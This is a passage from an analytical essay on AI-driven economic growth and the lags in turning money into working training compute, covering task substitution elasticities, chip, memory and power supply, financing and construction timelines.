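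That result depends heavily on the cost of AI workers. If AI needed ten times as much computation, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. If chips and machines wore out at 30 percent a year, it would have to invest about 40 percent. But chips keep getting cheaper, and Erdil and Besiroglu think human-level AI may take another ten or twenty years, by which time an AI worker might cost a tenth or a hundredth as much.

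In their third argument, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some tasks will remain bottlenecks. If AI does 90 percent of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Even if that rise happens only once, growth averages at least 30 percent a year if it takes less than about eighteen years. They consider this the least robust of their arguments, because nobody knows what fraction of tasks will be left or how long the change will take. Davidson and colleagues' innovation-network model also allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

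### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu rate nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen even with widespread automation.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments restrict AI | Countries would give up great wealth and military power, and cheaper AI makes bans harder to enforce | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or machinery runs short | Output could grow about a hundredfold first | Unlikely |
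| Automation takes too long | The slowest plausible transition lasts 30 to 40 years, and the last tasks add the most output | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to deploy widely | People would have to keep an unusually large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Research becomes much harder | The number of AI workers can grow without new technology | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors in GDP have been small and not consistently in one direction | Unlikely |
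| Buyers prefer human work | If this protects 5 to 10 percent of tasks, output can still grow a thousandfold or more | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | None of them made it possible to expand labor through investment | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits production | Those limits are still far away | Very unlikely |

The estimate for land and energy is very rough. Built-up land covers about 1.5 percent of habitable land, and sunlight delivers about a thousand times the energy that people use. These figures show how much room there is on Earth, but they are little help in estimating how quickly anyone can build power stations. For machinery, the best precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15 percent, and explosive growth would need twice that peak.

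Erdil and Besiroglu take the safety objection more seriously than its rating might suggest. If people had to supervise AI so closely that they kept a quarter of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was one third, output would rise only eightfold. Growth would average 30 percent a year only if the rise took no more than eight years. They consider both values pessimistic but accept that the combination could block explosive growth.

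Erdil and Besiroglu rate five objections to explosive growth "unlikely", but if each had a 15 percent chance of being right and they were independent, there would be a 56 percent chance that at least one was right. Erdil and Besiroglu note that many of the objections depend on the same elasticity or on how useful extra intelligence turns out to be, so they aren't independent and the combined chance is lower. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly everything, and call any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low.

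Jones and Tonetti could accept much of Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth after near-complete automation, because growth in their own model also explodes once machines can do every task. The two pairs disagree mostly about the years before that. A forecast of when someone can afford to train transformative AI depends on those years, so Erdil and Besiroglu's case is of little use in making one.

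### The elasticity between tasks

Economists have many estimates of how easily capital replaces labor, but few of how easily one task replaces another. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, and use it as a guide to tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with an average elasticity of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Davidson's default ρ of −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.67, and GATE's default of −0.65 corresponds to 0.61.

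Jones and Tonetti have the better argument about what these estimates mean. When wages rise, firms buy machines partly to take over tasks that people used to do. Capital then appears to replace labor easily, even if the tasks are poor substitutes for each other. The measured elasticity between capital and labor is therefore an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, which is the one that matters for bottlenecks. The defaults in Davidson's model and GATE are probably too high as a result.

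Computers provide more direct evidence. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have risen as it became cheap and plentiful. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The decline is consistent with an elasticity of substitution below 1, but doesn't show how far below. This evidence also comes from computers that could do only a narrow range of work.

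The size of the gain depends heavily on the elasticity. Conversable Economist reports from Jones's article that replacing all cognitive labor, assumed to be half of economic inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. The "workers stay" formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2, but at 0.5 it gives a gain of 100 percent.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, argues that the elasticity stops mattering once machines can do the remaining human tasks. The important question is then how soon that happens.

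### Physical work and robots

Jones and Tonetti assume that half of labor income pays for cognitive work, a round number used for illustration. Many jobs combine cognitive and physical work. A larger physical share would lower the gain from AI that can only work through a computer.

Some physical work is already automated. Foundation for American Innovation's *A Cascade of Conscientiousness* (2026) points out that farming, mining, aviation and much of manufacturing employ few people relative to their output. Many mines have self-driving trucks, but replacing the driver saves little because the wage is small compared with the cost of fuel and maintenance for hauling 400 tons out of a pit. To raise output much, AI would have to make the fuel and the truck cheaper as well.

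Work in homes, in hospitals and on building sites is harder to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any such tasks that economic growth requires, and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, robot software mainly needs more data and compute, and the main obstacle is now ordinary hardware engineering.

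The evidence for that date is weak. Bayesian Investor cites demonstrations of dexterous robots and assumes that the trend in METR's time horizons extends to physical work, but METR measures software tasks. A robot folding a shirt in a laboratory also doesn't show that a million robots can do electrical work safely and cheaply. Jones offers self-driving cars as a warning, since most cars still have drivers more than twenty years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Newer learning methods may shorten the delay for other machines.

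The cost of robots could also limit growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu leave it out of their calculation. They cite a price of roughly $100,000 for an industrial robot that does work such as spot welding. Adding one to each $15,000 AI worker would raise the share of output that the economy must invest from 20 to about 83 percent. A $20,000 robot would raise it to about 36 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the investment needed, because a robot can work longer hours than a person and much work doesn't need one, but they show that explosive growth may not begin until robots are cheap as well as capable.

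Companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever holds them back. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticizes Jones and Tonetti for modeling new ideas as a general improvement across all tasks, when solving bottlenecks would bring the greatest rewards. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this argument with a model in which machines improve by collecting data. When tasks are complements, more investment goes to those with little data, and automation keeps spreading.

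Coey also objects that Jones and Tonetti base their model on decades of data from before modern AI, and that they leave out digital workers, whose numbers can grow through investment. Both are good reasons to expect faster automation than in the slow case in their model, but neither indicates how much faster. Coey acknowledges that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

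### Regulation

Laws can make a task a bottleneck even when AI is able to do it. If a court requires a human lawyer or a hospital requires a doctor's signature, the work still proceeds at a person's pace.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because a country that relaxed them could gain so much. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite treaties, rather than to nuclear power, which many countries restricted successfully. They also cite England's attempt to keep its textile machinery from foreign rivals. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s until England gave up in the 1840s.

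The English example shows that a government may fail to stop other countries from getting a technology, but it is weak evidence that rules at home will let the country's own hospitals adopt one quickly. Cotra's ceiling depends on the output of a single country. If that country is the United States, rules that slow adoption there would hold down the ceiling even if other economies boomed.

### How far and how soon the ceiling would rise

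Erdil and Besiroglu point out that each newly automated task adds more to output than the last, so a steady pace of automation gives slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end. The table shows this for an elasticity of 0.5, assuming that AI takes over one percent of all tasks each year and can do them in unlimited amounts, and that workers can move freely to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks AI already does | Growth of output over the next year | Rise in the ceiling so far |
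| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | none |
| 50% | 4% | 4 times |
| 80% | 11% | 25 times |
| 90% | 23% | 100 times |
| 95% | 56% | 400 times |

Economic growth passes 30 percent a year only when AI does about 92 percent of tasks. By then, developers have already trained most of the AI that a higher ceiling on training budgets was supposed to make affordable.

The first half of all tasks matters more for forecasting. Automating that half raises the ceiling by a factor of 1.35 to 4, depending on whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 0.5 and whether workers move. Training costs would grow by the same factor in 3 to 15 months if they kept tripling every year. The increase makes more difference once spending has reached the ceiling and training compute grows only 36 percent a year, as in Cotra's model. It would then bring a given training run forward by 1 to 4.5 years, provided the automation came early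 enough and the money bought working chips.

If some necessary tasks always need people, AI's boost to growth eventually ends. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth per person then falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, a ceiling on training budgets tied to output would rise by about 1.5 percent a year, half the rate Cotra assumed for growth without any help from AI.

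## The delay between money and working compute

A larger economy can pay for a larger training run, but the run can't start until the money has become working chips in a building with power. For a very large site, this takes two or three years if existing factories can supply the chips, and five or more if they can't.

### From income to a finished run

A developer can buy chips with profits or borrowed money, and borrowing on the largest scale takes months. Anthropic announced a $50 billion computing program in November 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the program had nearly that much debt financing by August 2026.

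The developer then needs chips, a building and electricity. The table combines Epoch AI's lead-time estimates with construction times from GlobeSt (2026), a memory maker's estimate in Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*, and waiting times for power equipment from Quartz (2026). Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers.

| Step | Time needed | What can happen meanwhile |
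| --- | --- | --- |
| Raising the money | up to 9 months | permits and site work |
| Buying chips that factories can already make | about 6 months | construction |
| Expanding an existing chip factory | about 2 years | construction |
| Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years | construction, memory expansion |
| Adding memory wafers | at least 4 to 5 years | construction, chip-factory expansion |
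| Building a large data center | just over 1 year to 3.6 years | chip-making, power supply |
| Getting large transformers | about 2.5 years | construction |
| Getting new gas turbines | up to 7 years | construction |
| Planning and building transmission lines | 5 to 10 years | construction |
| Training | about 2 months | nothing, since it needs working chips |

Construction times vary widely. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives around two years for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and 122 days for xAI's first Colossus site, although others had told xAI to expect two years. Meta's Hyperion site may take four or five years. When Epoch AI tracks sites by satellite, it assumes that developers need 150 days between a finished roof and first operation to finish the interior and install racks of chips and networking. Large sites open one building at a time, so developers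 can use some of the chips long before the whole site is ready.

Chips, buildings and power can proceed side by side, so only the slowest of them counts:

time for one circuit = raising money + slowest of (chips, building, power) + training + adoption

Suppose raising money takes half a year, construction takes two years, training takes two months, and businesses need another year to put the new model to work. One circuit of the economic loop then takes a little under four years. If a new factory has to be built to make the chips, it takes a little over six.

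### What delay does to growth

If each circuit raises output by 20 percent, output today is 1.2 times what it was one circuit ago. Annual growth is then

growth = 1.2^(1/years per circuit) − 1

The last column of the table shows how much each circuit would have to add to produce growth of 30 percent a year.

| Length of one circuit | Annual growth if each circuit adds 20% | Gain per circuit needed for 30% annual growth |
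| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 20% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9.5% | 69% |
| 4 years | 4.7% | 186% |
| 6 years | 3.1% | 383% |

Starting a new circuit every month doesn't shorten the delay, because each circuit still begins with the income available when it starts. If a circuit takes four years, money that people earned or borrowed in 2026 pays for the chips that raise output in 2030.

Delay also reduces how much a boom should change a forecast. If training compute follows income with a two-year delay, five years of 30 percent growth would leave it only twice as large as five years of 3 percent growth would, instead of 3.2 times as large without the delay. At Cotra's pace after spending reaches the ceiling, the boom would save 2.3 years instead of 3.8.

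Epoch AI argues that delay also slows spending, because investors won't commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. Each step takes longer than the one before. A developer spending less than $30 million can rent chips almost immediately, and one spending up to $1 billion can buy them in about six months. Spending around $3 billion requires building a new data center, spending $10 billion to $30 billion requires a very large one with its own power plant, and spending $300 billion requires a new chip factory.

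Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year to the delay between spending money and having working compute. OpenAI's stock was worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer delays would postpone this to about 2035. Epoch AI accepts that each tenfold increase might add only four months.

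The slowdown hadn't appeared by 2026, when OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled. The argument also assumes that investors wait for results before committing more money, but recent lending shows that they don't always.

### When more money buys higher prices

When factories can't make more chips, extra spending only raises the price. Over several years, though, higher prices give suppliers a reason to expand. If a price rise of 1 percent leads them to make s percent more chips, then

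chips bought ∝ spending^(s/(1 + s))

If the price elasticity of chip supply, s, is 0, extra money buys no more chips. Doubling the money buys 41 percent more chips when s is 1 and 68 percent more when s is 3. Cunningham and colleagues assume that chips increase in proportion to spending, which implies an infinite s. Setting s to 1 instead halves the strength of their economic loops.

Chip sales since 2023 suggest that supply responds well over two or three years. In data from Epoch AI, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar also rose about 2.5-fold, so the computing power bought per quarter grew roughly forty-fold over that period. The price of Nvidia's H100 chip even fell, from about $30,000 to $26,000.

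Performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while spending was rising fastest, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The timing of new chip designs explains this pattern better than a surge of money driving up prices, because the H100 was getting slightly cheaper during the slow period.

Prices could have fallen much further, though. Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), put Nvidia's earnings for 2025 at about $100 billion on revenue of $200 billion, so around half of what its customers paid was profit. Google gets its own TPU chips for roughly what its manufacturing partners charge, and in Epoch AI's data a dollar spent on its TPU v6e buys about 2.5 times the performance of one spent on Nvidia's GB300. An outside customer would get less performance per dollar from the TPU than Google does, because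 it would have to pay Google a margin too.

These profits are large compared with what suppliers invest. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, spent $150 billion on capital investment over five years, and Nvidia used about a fifth of its capacity. Patel and Dean spread that investment evenly over the five years and estimate that about $6 billion of it supported Nvidia's $200 billion of revenue in 2025. Nvidia could pay for new factories, though Patel and Dean doubt it will do so directly.

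Power equipment follows a similar pattern. The three largest makers of gas turbines expect to sell about $100 billion worth over five years, with roughly 100 gigawatts of generating capacity. Together they invest about $5 billion a year. If data-center companies paid double for those turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover twenty years of that investment. Power generation is only about 7 percent of a data center's cost, so the higher price might be worth paying to get electricity sooner.

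Suppliers hesitate to expand mainly because they remember earlier booms. At normal profit margins, a turbine factory pays off only if demand continues for ten to thirty years. Turbine makers expanded in the early 2000s when electricity demand seemed about to soar, and the collapse that followed nearly bankrupted some of them. Buyers who want faster expansion will therefore have to pay suppliers to take that risk. Part of any extra spending on AI would go to these payments before it bought more chips.

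### Chips that go out of date

Computing hardware loses its value much faster than the building around it. Patel and Dean assume that companies write off chips over three years and the building over 12 to 20. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The gap ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs. Older chips can still serve customers after that, but they are no longer much use for the largest training runs.

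A construction delay is therefore expensive if the chips have already arrived. A chip that is useful for three years loses a sixth of its working life if it sits in a warehouse for six months, and the developer still has to repay any loan used to buy it. This is why Patel and Dean put speed ahead of cost when comparing power sources. A gas turbine that costs more to run than a nuclear reactor can be cheaper overall if it starts years earlier.

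Obsolescence makes little difference while purchases grow quickly. If the computing power that companies buy grows 2.5-fold a year and lasts three years, the amount they retire each year equals only about 6 percent of what they buy. At 36 percent annual growth, as in Cotra's model after spending reaches the ceiling, it equals about 40 percent. Companies therefore have to keep buying new chips just to keep the computing power gained from an economic boom, and replacement becomes a serious cost at the stage when a higher ceiling is supposed to matter most.

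### Memory and power

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, is the clearest shortage at present. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026. If memory doubled in price, the components would cost almost two-thirds more.

Yang and Li, in *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*, reported in July 2026 that SK Hynix chief executive Kwak Noh-jung expected demand for memory to exceed supply beyond 2030. According to Digital Watch, Chey Tae-won, chairman of the parent company, told reporters that the whole industry would fall more than 20 percent short of demand through 2030. He blamed a lack of wafer capacity.

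These executives sell memory, so they benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign longer contracts at higher prices. But their investment plans fit their forecast. *SK Chair Sees Memory Shortage Through 2030* (TrendForce, 2026) reports that SK aims to double its wafer capacity in five years, or only about 15 percent growth a year. The company broke ground on a memory plant in Indiana in August. *There Are No Signs of a Memory Downturn* (Lee, 2026) reports that SK also thinks a sudden glut is less likely than in the past. A supplier with that view has more reason to build, but a factory it starts now will add little supply before 2030.

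The number of AI chips can still grow faster than the number of memory factories for a while, because chipmakers can divert memory from other products. In 2025, demand for AI chips drove up memory prices for phones, cars and game consoles. This diversion works only until the other buyers have little left to give up, and it raises AI output partly by reducing other output. Better designs also help by getting more memory from each wafer.

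Data center developers can avoid some of the long waits for power. Patel and Dean say that connecting a large new power source to the American grid takes more than five years, so many developers generate power on site. OpenAI's Abilene site will start with its own gas generators and connect to the grid later. The wait for new turbines can be as long as seven years, so some data centers use refurbished jet engines instead.

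The existing grid also has spare capacity for most of the year. A Duke University study that Patel and Dean cite found room for another 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts in total by late 2027. That is about 5 percent of what the country generates, so getting a gigawatt to one place is a bigger problem than the total supply of electricity.

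The power capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so 404 Media's claim that building power infrastructure fast enough for AI is physically and economically impossible is too strong as a description of the past two years. But 404 Media also reports that residents have begun to fight construction, partly because data centers raise the cost of energy for everyone. Their objections could still add years to particular projects, and more money won't necessarily remove them.

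### Investing before the income arrives

Companies can buy chips before AI enriches the economy. Patel and Dean estimate that annual capital spending on behalf of OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly by Amazon and Microsoft, was about $100 billion in 2025. That was five times the two developers' revenue.

Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced its $50 billion program. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU chips for it. Broadcom, which profits from supplying the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion paid for data centers at five sites, where Google agreed to absorb part of the losses if the tenant defaulted. Epoch AI concludes that financing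 probably won't be the immediate limit on compute growth at the largest developers.

This evidence applies well to a developer backed by rich suppliers, but less well to the whole industry. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would depend more on borrowing or savings. In its introduction to a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies, The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck and says data centers could require nearly $7 trillion of investment by 2030.

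A developer that borrows doesn't have to wait for income, but it still has to wait for hardware. Anthropic's TPU lenders release their money in about sixteen stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, long before most of the new chips were due. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers faced usage limits and outages in April because the company lacked capacity. Anthropic had invested well ahead of its income and still ordered too little. Ordering too much would also have been dangerous, because it would have had to pay for idle chips.

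Early investment can cancel the delay only if investors foresee the growth. If everyone expected output to grow by 30 percent a year, lenders could fund chips now for an economy 2.9 times as large in four years. The compute would arrive on time, and a forecaster should tie the ceiling to expected output instead of current output. If the boom came as a surprise, nobody would have ordered the chips in advance, and the full delay would apply. Executives in surveys and most economic forecasters still expect modest gains, so an explosive boom would surprise most people who build power stations and memory factories, even if it didn't surprise AI developers.

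### Past growth in supply

The supply of AI compute has grown fast despite these delays. Epoch AI estimates that the total available has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Its later count, published in October 2026, measures the new capacity sold each quarter. Those sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from sixfold growth in 2023. If sales keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow to that rate.

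Neither figure is a sign that expansion is about to stop. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubling in one quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips.

Much of the past growth relied on existing capacity. Data centers took over power connections from closed steel mills and car factories, and AI chips took a growing share of TSMC's production. Nvidia used about a fifth of TSMC's capacity in 2025. Performance per chip has improved about 1.6-fold a year, so supplying 2.5 times as much compute each year takes roughly 1.6 times as many chips. If Nvidia's production grew at that rate and each chip used as much factory capacity as before, Nvidia would fill all of TSMC's 2025 capacity in less than four years. TSMC is expanding, so this won't happen so soon. But the shift from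 using old factories to building new ones probably falls within the period that most AI forecasts cover.

Past growth is a good guide to the next year or two because companies have already ordered much of the equipment for that period. It is a weaker guide to the 2030s because spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks expanding chip production faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

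Supply may be less of a problem once spending reaches a ceiling. Today's shortages exist because spending has doubled or tripled each year, while memory makers plan to grow by around 15 percent. If spending grew only as fast as the economy, suppliers could easily keep up with 3 percent growth and probably with 10 percent. More of any extra income would then go to additional chips and less to higher prices. Each factory would still take years to build, and growth of 30 percent would strain suppliers again.

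### Whether AI can shorten the wait

AI might speed up the construction of its own data centers and chip factories. It could probably help first with desk work such as planning, design and permit applications. Epoch AI suggests that AI could optimize project designs and that robots could do more of the building, but it calls both very speculative. Epoch doesn't expect shorter lead times to prevent a slowdown.

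xAI's 122-day project shows that a determined company can cut construction times without advanced AI. Patel and Dean suggest making entire computing halls in factories, complete with racks, cooling and power equipment, and delivering them as modules. This could replace much of the 18 months that crews now spend assembling a data center on site.

Labor may be harder to expand. The Abilene site employed more than 5,000 people to build 1.2 gigawatts, so 100 gigawatts would take about 417,000 at the same rate. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. Patel and Dean think high wages could attract enough of them for the next few years. Large numbers of capable robots could later remove the limit, as in Forethought's chip-production loop, but someone would have to build them first. In Patel and Dean's more optimistic scenario, world growth reaches 30 percent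 in 2035, but the leading company doesn't build a gigawatt a week until 2036.

The benefit also depends on which step AI speeds up. If it cut data-center construction from two years to one, the four-year circuit described earlier would take less than three. If each circuit added 20 percent, growth would then be 7.1 percent a year instead of 5.1. But if the chips had to come from a factory that took five years to build, faster data-center construction would make no difference, because the building would stand empty until the chips arrived.
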